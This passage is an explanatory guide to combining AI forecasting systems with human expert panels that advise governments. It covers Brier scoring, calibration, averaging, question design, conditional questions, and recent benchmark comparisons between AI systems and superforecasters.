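# Combining AI forecasts with human expert panels that advise policymakers

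## How expert panels and AI systems make forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

Governments often have to act before they know how events will turn out, and many ask a panel of specialists for advice. A foreign ministry may want to know whether a ceasefire will last, or a health agency whether an outbreak will cross a border. The panel's members read the evidence, discuss it and report to the official who has to decide. In the past few years, AI systems that use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to answer the same questions, so a government can now compare its panel's forecast with an AI system's. By July 2026, several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people researchers had selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have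 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Why policymakers need a number

Advisers have traditionally expressed probabilities in words. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had read it as much lower. When he then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

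In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the phrase as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with that story, then measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are put into vague words. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, to the middle of the band each would fall into on a verbal scale. Rounding to two bands, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", increased the average error by 31 percent, and rounding to three bands increased it by 12 percent. The seven-step scale that US intelligence now recommends increased it by only 0.7 percent overall, but by 6 percent for the superforecasters.

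The rounding test is fairly direct evidence against some analysts' objection that a number makes a hunch look more rigorous than it is, because removing meaningless detail would not have made the forecasts less accurate. The small loss of accuracy on the seven-step scale also assumes that writer and reader attach the same range of probabilities to each word, which the members of Kent's board did not do even after working over the text together. An organiser can also average a probability with others, compare it with a threshold for action, and score it once the outcome is known.

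Suppose a foreign ministry asks eight specialists how likely a ceasefire is to hold until 30 June. Each makes an independent forecast by recording a probability before seeing anyone else's. The eight forecasts are 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. Their average, 0.675, is the panel forecast.

### The intelligence tournaments

Much of the evidence on such numbers comes from forecasting competitions. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts and comparing them with what happened. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) summarises Tetlock's 2005 book as finding that the experts did barely better than chance. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete on hundreds of forecasting questions. Its programme, *Aggregative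 Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, sought better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgements of many analysts. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won the tournament every year with volunteers. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that short online training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year. The original superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2 percent one year, kept their lead the next, which luck alone would not produce. A successor programme, IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, combined human forecasters with statistical models until it closed in May 2020.

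Applying these results to a government panel requires some care. The forecasters were volunteers, not serving officials, and on average they made their predictions 76 days before the questions closed. A panel that looks five years ahead has much less evidence to rely on.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over *n* questions it is the average of those squares:

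Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the ceasefire holds, the panel's forecast scores (0.675 − 1)² = 0.106. If the ceasefire collapses, it scores (0.675 − 0)² = 0.456. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A panellist who believes the probability is 0.675 might want to report 0.90 to sound decisive. Given her belief, she should expect a score of 0.219 if she reports 0.675 and a worse score of 0.270 if she reports 0.90. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

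Published Brier scores come on several scales, and confusing them can make one forecaster look twice as bad as an equally accurate one. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "happens" and "does not happen", so their scores run from 0 to 2. Others multiply scores by 100. For example, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) gives a score of 14.7 for people forecasting alone, which is 0.147 on the ordinary scale. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, also has an index on which higher is better. Readers can check which scale is in use by working out what a constant forecast of 0.5 would score.

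| Scale | Always answering 0.5 | 0.675, ceasefire holds | 0.675, ceasefire collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| Brier, 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.911 |
| Brier × 100 | 25 | 10.6 | 45.6 |
| ForecastBench index | 50 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

The score on a single forecast cannot show whether the result came from skill or luck. A panel that gave a ceasefire a 0.675 probability of holding may have judged the evidence well even if the ceasefire then collapsed. Calibration, which is assessed over many forecasts, is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of forty events a probability of 0.70, about 28 of them will occur.

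Useful forecasts are well calibrated and also separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 60 percent of ceasefires in a region survive their first six months. A forecaster who gives every ceasefire a 0.60 chance of surviving is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell a solid truce from a shaky one. A second forecaster gives half of the ceasefires a 0.90 chance and the other half 0.30, and 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second survive. She is equally well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.15, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Researchers favour the Brier score partly because it reflects both qualities.

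### Why a panel's average beats most of its members

If the ceasefire holds, the eight panellists' individual scores average 0.114, while their average forecast scores 0.106. If it collapses, the figures are 0.464 and 0.456. In both cases the gap is 0.008, the variance of the eight forecasts. Because squaring gives large misses extra weight, the average forecast never scores worse than the panellists do on average. It can score worse than the best panellist, such as the one who forecast 0.85 and would score 0.023 if the ceasefire held, but nobody could identify her in advance from this question alone.

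Averaging helps mainly because people err in different directions. One panellist may have missed a news report, while another gives too much weight to a war she once covered, and these errors partly cancel in the average. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues reviewed the tournament data and found that the average's advantage over a typical individual came almost entirely from this reduction in noise. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that every panellist shares.

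Averaging forecasts reduces error less when the forecasters' errors are positively correlated. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of the average of *n* forecasts' error as σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. With eight forecasters, the variance falls to one eighth of σ² when ρ = 0, but only to 0.56σ² when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 0.5σ².

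Error correlation is therefore the main thing to monitor when panellists see one another's forecasts or an AI's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites experiments in which seeing other people's predictions narrowed the range of opinion and could make the average less accurate. It describes an AI that many people consult privately as a new form of the same influence. But people who work alone cannot share what they know, and the tournament's teams beat its solitary forecasters. Panellists can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording their own forecasts before they talk.

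### How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

An AI forecaster is a system that gives a probability for a stated question. Today it is usually a language model with search tools, and its forecast is the average of several runs. Designs differ in detail but follow similar steps.

The system first breaks the question up. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how software from the company Cassi, among the most accurate on ForecastBench, writes sub-questions and search queries. For the ceasefire, these might cover how long comparable truces lasted, whether either side reported violations this week, and when talks resume.

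The system then searches for information, because a language model's own knowledge stops where its training data end. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which the model chooses each search query based on the results of the last one. On 64 questions from a live prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the model keeps a short written summary of the evidence and a provisional probability, and revises both after every step.

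The system then repeats the whole exercise, because a single run may miss a key article or fix on the wrong historical comparison. The Bridgewater system makes ten independent runs. On a ForecastBench question set, single runs scored 0.118 on average, and averaging ten runs improved this to 0.114, with most of the gain coming from the first handful. As with a panel, averaging cancels out individual errors but not shared ones, so ten runs of one model, which share its errors, are not equivalent to ten panellists. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models also make highly correlated predictions, so mixing accurate but dissimilar models works better than sampling one model repeatedly.

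When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all ten forecasts and write a final one, the result was worse than the plain average (0.117) because the model gave outliers too much weight. They got a better score, 0.1125, with a supervising model that found where the forecasts disagreed, ran new searches to settle the disagreements, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change.

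The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 0.5, so their system converts the probability to log odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies by about 1.73, and converts back. If the runs on the ceasefire averaged 0.44, this would give 0.40. On the same test set, the correction improved the plain average's score from 0.114 to 0.108, a larger gain than the supervising model produced. Cassi skips this step because it found that recent models are already broadly calibrated. Its system compares its answer with the market price where one exists, and reviews any large disagreement. That helps accuracy, but the resulting forecast already includes a human crowd's opinion, which matters to an organiser who wants a separate view.

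These systems have little in common with the machine forecasts in studies from 2017 to 2020. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, describe SAGE, a platform in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. It relied mainly on time-series models such as ARIMA, which extend the past values of a single quantity into the future. These models suited questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019, but only about 45 percent of the competition's questions had a clearly matching series. A question about whether a ceasefire will hold would not have had one, whereas a language model can read a communiqué or a ceasefire monitor's report. The older methods remain strong on purely numerical questions. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, find no established evidence that language models extrapolate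 number series better than specialised models do. How people treated time-series forecasts is therefore an imperfect guide to how they will treat a written argument that ends with a probability.

### Three roles for the AI

The AI forecaster gives the ceasefire a 0.40 probability of holding, and the panel gives it 0.675. If the ceasefire holds, the AI will score 0.360 and the panel 0.106. If it collapses, the AI will score 0.160 and the panel 0.456. The outcome is unknown when the panel meets, and how the disagreement is handled depends on the role the organiser has given the AI.

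When the AI acts as an adviser, each panellist sees its probability and may then revise their own, so the AI can change the panel forecast itself. For example, a panellist at 0.70 who sees 0.40 may move lower. SAGE showed some of its users a model's forecasts, and *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) used the platform to estimate how much weight people gave the model. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, 2024) let 991 participants consult a language-model assistant while they answered six questions. Some got an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice, and others got one designed to be overconfident.

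When the AI is used as a separate source, panellists don't see its forecast while they make their own, and the organiser combines the forecasts by formula. Alur and colleagues similarly combined an AI's forecasts with market prices on a hard set of 1,610 questions. The AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a mix with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106. A less accurate source can still improve the combined forecast if it errs on different questions.

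An AI used as a research assistant finds reports, counts past truces and checks facts, but gives no probability. One group of SAGE users worked in roughly these conditions, with news articles and historical charts but no model forecast. Schoenegger's comparison group also had an assistant that gave no specific forecasting advice, but it was a weaker model, so the study cannot isolate the effect of withholding the number. Panellists who are not shown a forecast cannot anchor on it (stay too close to a number they have seen). They can still lose some independence. If all eight read the same AI-written briefing and it omits a militia commander's statement, their errors will be correlated even though none of them saw a forecast.

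## Writing the questions the panel will forecast

A minister may wonder whether the ceasefire will last, but the panel's forecast can be scored only if the question names an event, a date and a source that will settle the answer. "Will the ceasefire hold until 30 June?" specifies only the date. One panellist may think a night of shelling ends a ceasefire, while another may think only a ground offensive does. Some of the gap between the panel's 0.675 and the AI forecaster's 0.40 may then come from different definitions, and a combined forecast would average answers to two different questions.

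Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe a "clairvoyance test" for wording in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Their question on nuclear proliferation concerned countries that would officially declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion. This wording settles most cases, but it leaves out a country such as Israel, which does not admit to its arsenal. Any precise question leaves something out, so covering one concern usually takes several questions.

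### From one worry to three questions

| Question, closing on 30 June | What settles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the monitoring mission report fewer than 100 conflict deaths in every week? | The mission's weekly bulletins | Land seized with little bloodshed, and deaths where monitors cannot go |
| Will either government announce that it no longer observes the ceasefire? | The two governments' official statements | Fighting that both sides deny or blame on militias |
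| Will the two governments sign an extension? | The text the mediator publishes | A truce that carries on without a signature |

Suppose the organiser uses the deaths question to define "hold", because the minister fears casualties most, and has the panel forecast the other two questions as well. If the panel expects many deaths that week but no announcement ending the truce, the minister should prepare for fighting to continue while the truce formally remains in place.

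The source named in a question may not publish the data needed to settle it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster settled 100 AI-written questions by hand, and three turned out to have no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the figures. Open Philanthropy points out that, over longer periods, an agency may stop measuring something reliably. The deaths question therefore needs a fallback, such as a named news agency's count, in case the monitors leave.

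Bosse and colleagues also found that questions are hard to resolve when nobody would report that the event didn't happen. An invasion would be widely reported, but a minor sanctions listing might not be, so finding no sign of one proves little. Questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no", so a panel that asks many of them will learn mostly that institutions are slow.

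It also helps to ask the AI the same question in several forms. If it gives a 0.40 chance that the ceasefire holds and, asked separately, a 0.75 chance that it fails, the two add up to more than 1 and neither should go to the panel yet. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with opposites, sets of exclusive alternatives, and chains in which one event implied the next. The forecaster's answers often broke the rules of probability. Adjusting the numbers to make them consistent improved its Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related answers and reconcile them improved the score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and removed more than 80 percent of the inconsistency. A panel's staff can do something similar by reading the AI's reasoning wherever its answers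 conflict.

### Conditional questions and the effect of a policy

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander listed the questions he most wanted answered, including whether selling US chips to China would help it win the AI race. Many were conditional, about the distant future or hard to settle, and the same would be true of a ministry's list.

A conditional question has the form "If the government imposes sanctions by 1 April, will the ceasefire hold until 30 June?" Organisers usually pair it with "If it does not...", and they can score only the one whose condition comes true. The difference between the two answers is not a reliable estimate of the effect of sanctions when something else influences both the decision and the outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding.

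Suppose the ministry faces 100 ceasefires like this one. Troops are massing at the line in 50 of them, and the ministry imposes sanctions in 40 of those. It imposes sanctions in only 10 of the 50 calm cases. Suppose too that sanctions raise the share of ceasefires that hold by ten percentage points in both groups.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Troops massing | 20 of 40 hold (50%) | 4 of 10 hold (40%) |
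| Calm | 9 of 10 hold (90%) | 32 of 40 hold (80%) |
| All cases | 29 of 50 hold (58%) | 36 of 50 hold (72%) |

A panel that knew all this would correctly forecast 0.58 with sanctions and 0.72 without, and no forecaster could have a better expected score. But a minister who read the difference between these forecasts as the effect of sanctions would drop a policy that works.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, describes a play-money market from 2022 that put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The implied chance without a declaration was 5.4 percent. Clashes between aircraft might explain the gap. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were bolder than people thought, and bolder leaders might have done other dangerous things.

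Officials also know things that forecasters don't, so their decision hints at what they know. As Dynomight recounts, the economist Robin Hanson made this point in 2013. Dynomight illustrates a related problem with a coin that you think has a 40 percent chance of landing heads. If someone will flip it only after a scan has shown at least an even chance of heads, your forecast of heads if it is flipped should be at least 50 percent. Similarly, if the ministry will impose sanctions only once new intelligence favours them, a forecast that assumes sanctions already reflects that favourable intelligence.

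An organiser can reduce these distortions but not remove them. If the decision comes well before the outcome, as with the 1 April date, a collapse in May cannot cause the sanctions, but troops massing in March can still cause both the sanctions and the collapse. Asking separately about the tense and calm cases recovers the ten-point effect in the table, provided the panel has thought of the right factor. Deciding at random would remove the distortions, but no ministry will decide on sanctions that way.

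Splitting a question on ten yes-or-no factors produces 1,024 combinations, too many for eight specialists, but an AI forecaster can work through them for a modest fee. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that at least one company already does something like this, and that no study has measured how well it works. He also reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they only partly understood what a conditional was. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below top superforecasters on these questions.

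Causal forecasts are hard to test because history runs only once. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) got around this in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and played both versions on. When told of the change, all nine models in their main comparison moved their forecasts closer to the altered game's outcome. But in a separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary versions of the change-of-government questions and 0.360 on the altered ones (lower is better), which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. This was a pilot in a game with rule-based opponents, so it supports caution about AI answers to "what if" questions more than it supports discounting them by any particular amount.

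Once a policy is in place, researchers can at best estimate what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) fitted a statistical model to activity on the Chinese platform Weibo before each of five policy changes, projected it forward, and counted the policy as having an effect only if later activity differed from the projection by more than 20 percent. A ministry could settle some of its own policy questions this way if it fixed the method in advance. The panel's scores would then depend partly on the quality of the model.

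### Distant dates

Tetlock put questions about events up to 25 years away to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and he and his colleagues scored the answers in 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would become declared nuclear powers, against 0.057 for the others. On changes to national borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance. Error also grew with distance about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed, but the contrast suggests that how far ahead a panel can usefully look depends on the topic. Technology may be even harder to forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, from 2018, cites a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers that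 judged 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts successful up to ten years ahead and 14 percent beyond that.

People also make arithmetic mistakes when forecasting over long horizons. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year, independently of other years, its chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*T*, which is about 10 percent for a decade and 63 percent for a century. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100 percent for the century, while others still give 1 percent. Asking for probabilities at several dates makes both mistakes visible.

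The largest recent source of evidence on specialists' forecasts of global risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation,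 which gave weak evidence that it beat "nothing will change" but not that it beat the trend rule.

Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the choice of questions affects how skilled a panel looks. An organiser should record both rules' answers next to the panel's. The rules would have failed on some of the surprises. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

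The tournament gives a ministry little basis for using short-run accuracy to decide whose view of the distant future to trust, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risks. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Rare disasters

If no epidemic comes, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.05 have squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.0025. Both look excellent, and an organiser would need a great many such questions to learn which forecaster was better. A coarse answer scale can also hide differences between small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues offered steps of 0.1 and told people to round very small chances down, and 65 percent of all the answers were zero. Panellists forecasting disasters need a scale that lets them enter probabilities as small as 0.002.

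Asking only whether a number will pass a threshold can also hide an AI's worst errors. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about thirty language models on forecasting ranges for quantities whose rapid growth eventually breaks, including epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. In one test, models saw the first twelve weeks of each of 1,339 measles seasons in US states from before the vaccine. The more capable models gave better ranges two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, because they pushed the top of the range up along the early growth curve. Yes-or-no scoring did not reveal the problem. In one hyperinflation case, Claude Opus 4.6's answer mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

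Naming the subject helped the models with Covid-19 but not with hyperinflation. For an outbreak, then, the panel and the AI should both give a probability and low, middle and high figures for cases, and someone should ask what would end the growth. Merrill and colleagues found no such reversal for influenza, which grew less explosively, or for series that grew in a straight line.

### Questions that depend on secrets

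Tournaments need outcomes that anyone can check, so they provide little evidence about forecasts that rest on classified information. If the ministry wants to know whether a militia commander has secretly agreed to disarm, the organiser can instead ask a question with a public answer, such as whether monitors will report his unit handing in heavy weapons by 30 June, though this would miss a deal he later breaks. Alternatively, a cleared official who takes no part in the forecasting can settle the original question on a fixed date and keep a sealed record.

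Unequal access to information also makes it harder to compare the panel's forecasts with the AI's. If three panellists have read an intercepted message and the AI has seen only public reports, their disagreement with it may be more informative than one based on the same evidence. Before anyone forecasts, the organiser should record who has access to such material. Typing the question into an outside company's AI system may also reveal what the ministry is watching.

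### Who writes the questions

Whoever chooses the questions largely determines what the advice can cover. If a ministry asks only whether sanctions will preserve a truce, it will get no forecast of how the sanctions would affect food prices.

How much AI can help with drafting depends on how it is used. In late 2025 Ryan Adler, who leads the question team at Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had four chatbots draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) found that ChatGPT favoured questions about UN action, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty counts that don't exist. Claude set a 50 percent threshold for sanctions with no way to measure it, and Grok's questions often could not be resolved until long after the fighting. Adler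 has a stake in the result, since he writes questions for a living and his firm competes with AI forecasters, but readers can check each fault against the questions' wording.

Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, got much better questions from their AI system by discarding most of what it wrote. AI agents with web access turned 2,500 news articles and company analyses into 14,073 questions. Other agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could later resolve it. Filtering on these grades and removing duplicates left 1,499. The researchers estimate that about 4 percent of these would need cancelling, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. Outside forecasters accepted 75 percent of a sample of 149, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as flawed. But the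 filter also biases the selection, because every surviving question had to resolve within about three months and be easy for an AI to check online. That would exclude most of the long-term and secret questions a ministry cares about.

A sponsor who drafts the questions knows which decision is coming and when, so the answers are likely to be useful. But the sponsor can also leave out questions whose answers would be unwelcome. Panellists know which local signs matter, and drafting the questions forces them to agree on definitions before they estimate probabilities. Drafting takes time they may not have, though, and they may favour their own subjects or questions on which they expect to score well.

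Having an AI draft questions and the panel veto the bad ones is fast, and it gives panellists dozens of variants to choose from. But a veto can't add a question nobody thought of, such as one about a militia commander. The risk of missing questions grows when the same model both drafts and forecasts, because it may overlook the same things both times.

For most panels, it is probably best to have both the panellists and an AI model write questions. The sponsor describes the decision, and each panellist writes a question or two before seeing any AI draft. A model other than the one that will forecast then suggests additions and checks for vague wording. The panel can remove or add questions until a fixed date, after which nobody changes the list. The organiser keeps the rejected questions and records who removed each one and why, so that a later reviewer can see whether the sponsor dropped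 inconvenient questions.

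## Checking how accurate an AI forecaster is before using it

Once the panel has fixed its questions, its staff need to find out how far to trust the AI's answers. Most of the evidence comes from public tournaments. In 2026, the best AI systems in these tournaments were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. These results aren't enough for a ministry to judge how well one system will forecast ceasefires, because many entrants owed much of their accuracy to a market price that the organisers had shown them, and a ministry's questions often have no market.

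### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round contains 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling templates with regularly updated statistics such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so the outcomes can't be in a model's training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

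In July 2026 the highest-ranked system, from Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41 percent of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before calling a gap real, so the institute could not distinguish any of these systems from the superforecasters' median. A noisy test can also miss real gaps, but the institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

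Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute gives this more weight than the dataset results, where AI had matched the superforecasters in May, because market questions more often call for judgement about one-off events. Progress was also faster than the institute had projected. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, the institute's extrapolation in October 2025 had put parity at November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

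This comparison rests on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters who answered once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. AI entries had answered as many as 3,076 resolved market questions, but none of those 57.

Because the superforecasters and Cassi's system answered different questions, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220. The institute then adds back the market's average score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and converts the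 total to its 0 to 100 index. The superforecasters got 75.6 and Cassi's system got 76.6.

That average changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed, so anyone comparing index scores should take both from the same day. Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions had favored the superforecasters. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

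The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but the ForecastBench evidence he cited was still the July comparison.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids having to extrapolate by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same week. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site picks for their record and for explaining their reasoning clearly, answered 99 of the season's 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked 173 bots, or automated AI forecasters, on the other questions and made a team of the best ten, so a bot couldn't earn its place through luck on the shared questions.

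The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so they had slightly fresher news, but they did not see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus then compares the two teams' median forecasts. On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

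and if the answer is "no", the formula uses the probabilities each team gave to "no". If the AI's 0.40 faced the panel's 0.675 and the ceasefire held, the AI would score −52. If it collapsed, the AI would score +61. A season's average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
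|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, estimated from the p-value |

The professionals have led every time, but by summer 2026 the lead was tiny. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that lead, using a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. The spring p-value of 0.247 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.49. The summer p-value and the size of the lead together imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the summer data are consistent with a modest lead for either team.

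The early seasons are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Metaculus reported that the bot "team" in Q4 2024 was a single bot. The 2024 seasons also had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on other types, which may explain part of the widening in 2025. The bots' 2026 results are more impressive because the spring questions included all three types.

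Individual professionals kept an edge for longer than the team did. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The professionals outscored the bot team on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals seem to have usually been a little closer to the truth and occasionally much further from it.

In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A ministry that averages every AI forecast it can find will probably do worse than one that picks a few systems with good records.

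The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, an open seasonal tournament in which bots and people compete on one leaderboard. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. A few weeks before the summer Cup ended, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in spring, but nonetheless describes the Cups as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

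Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Rankings also depend on which entrants they include. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3 percent. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

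### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment has published the most detailed criticism of ForecastBench. It sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the finding, but most of its points rest on facts that the institute accepts.

One complaint is that AI systems, which improve every month, are compared with a human score from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters behind that score worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the company's own research found that teams beat individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says each question had about eight superforecasters on average, while even a small commercial job would use 16 or more. The institute that runs ForecastBench concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

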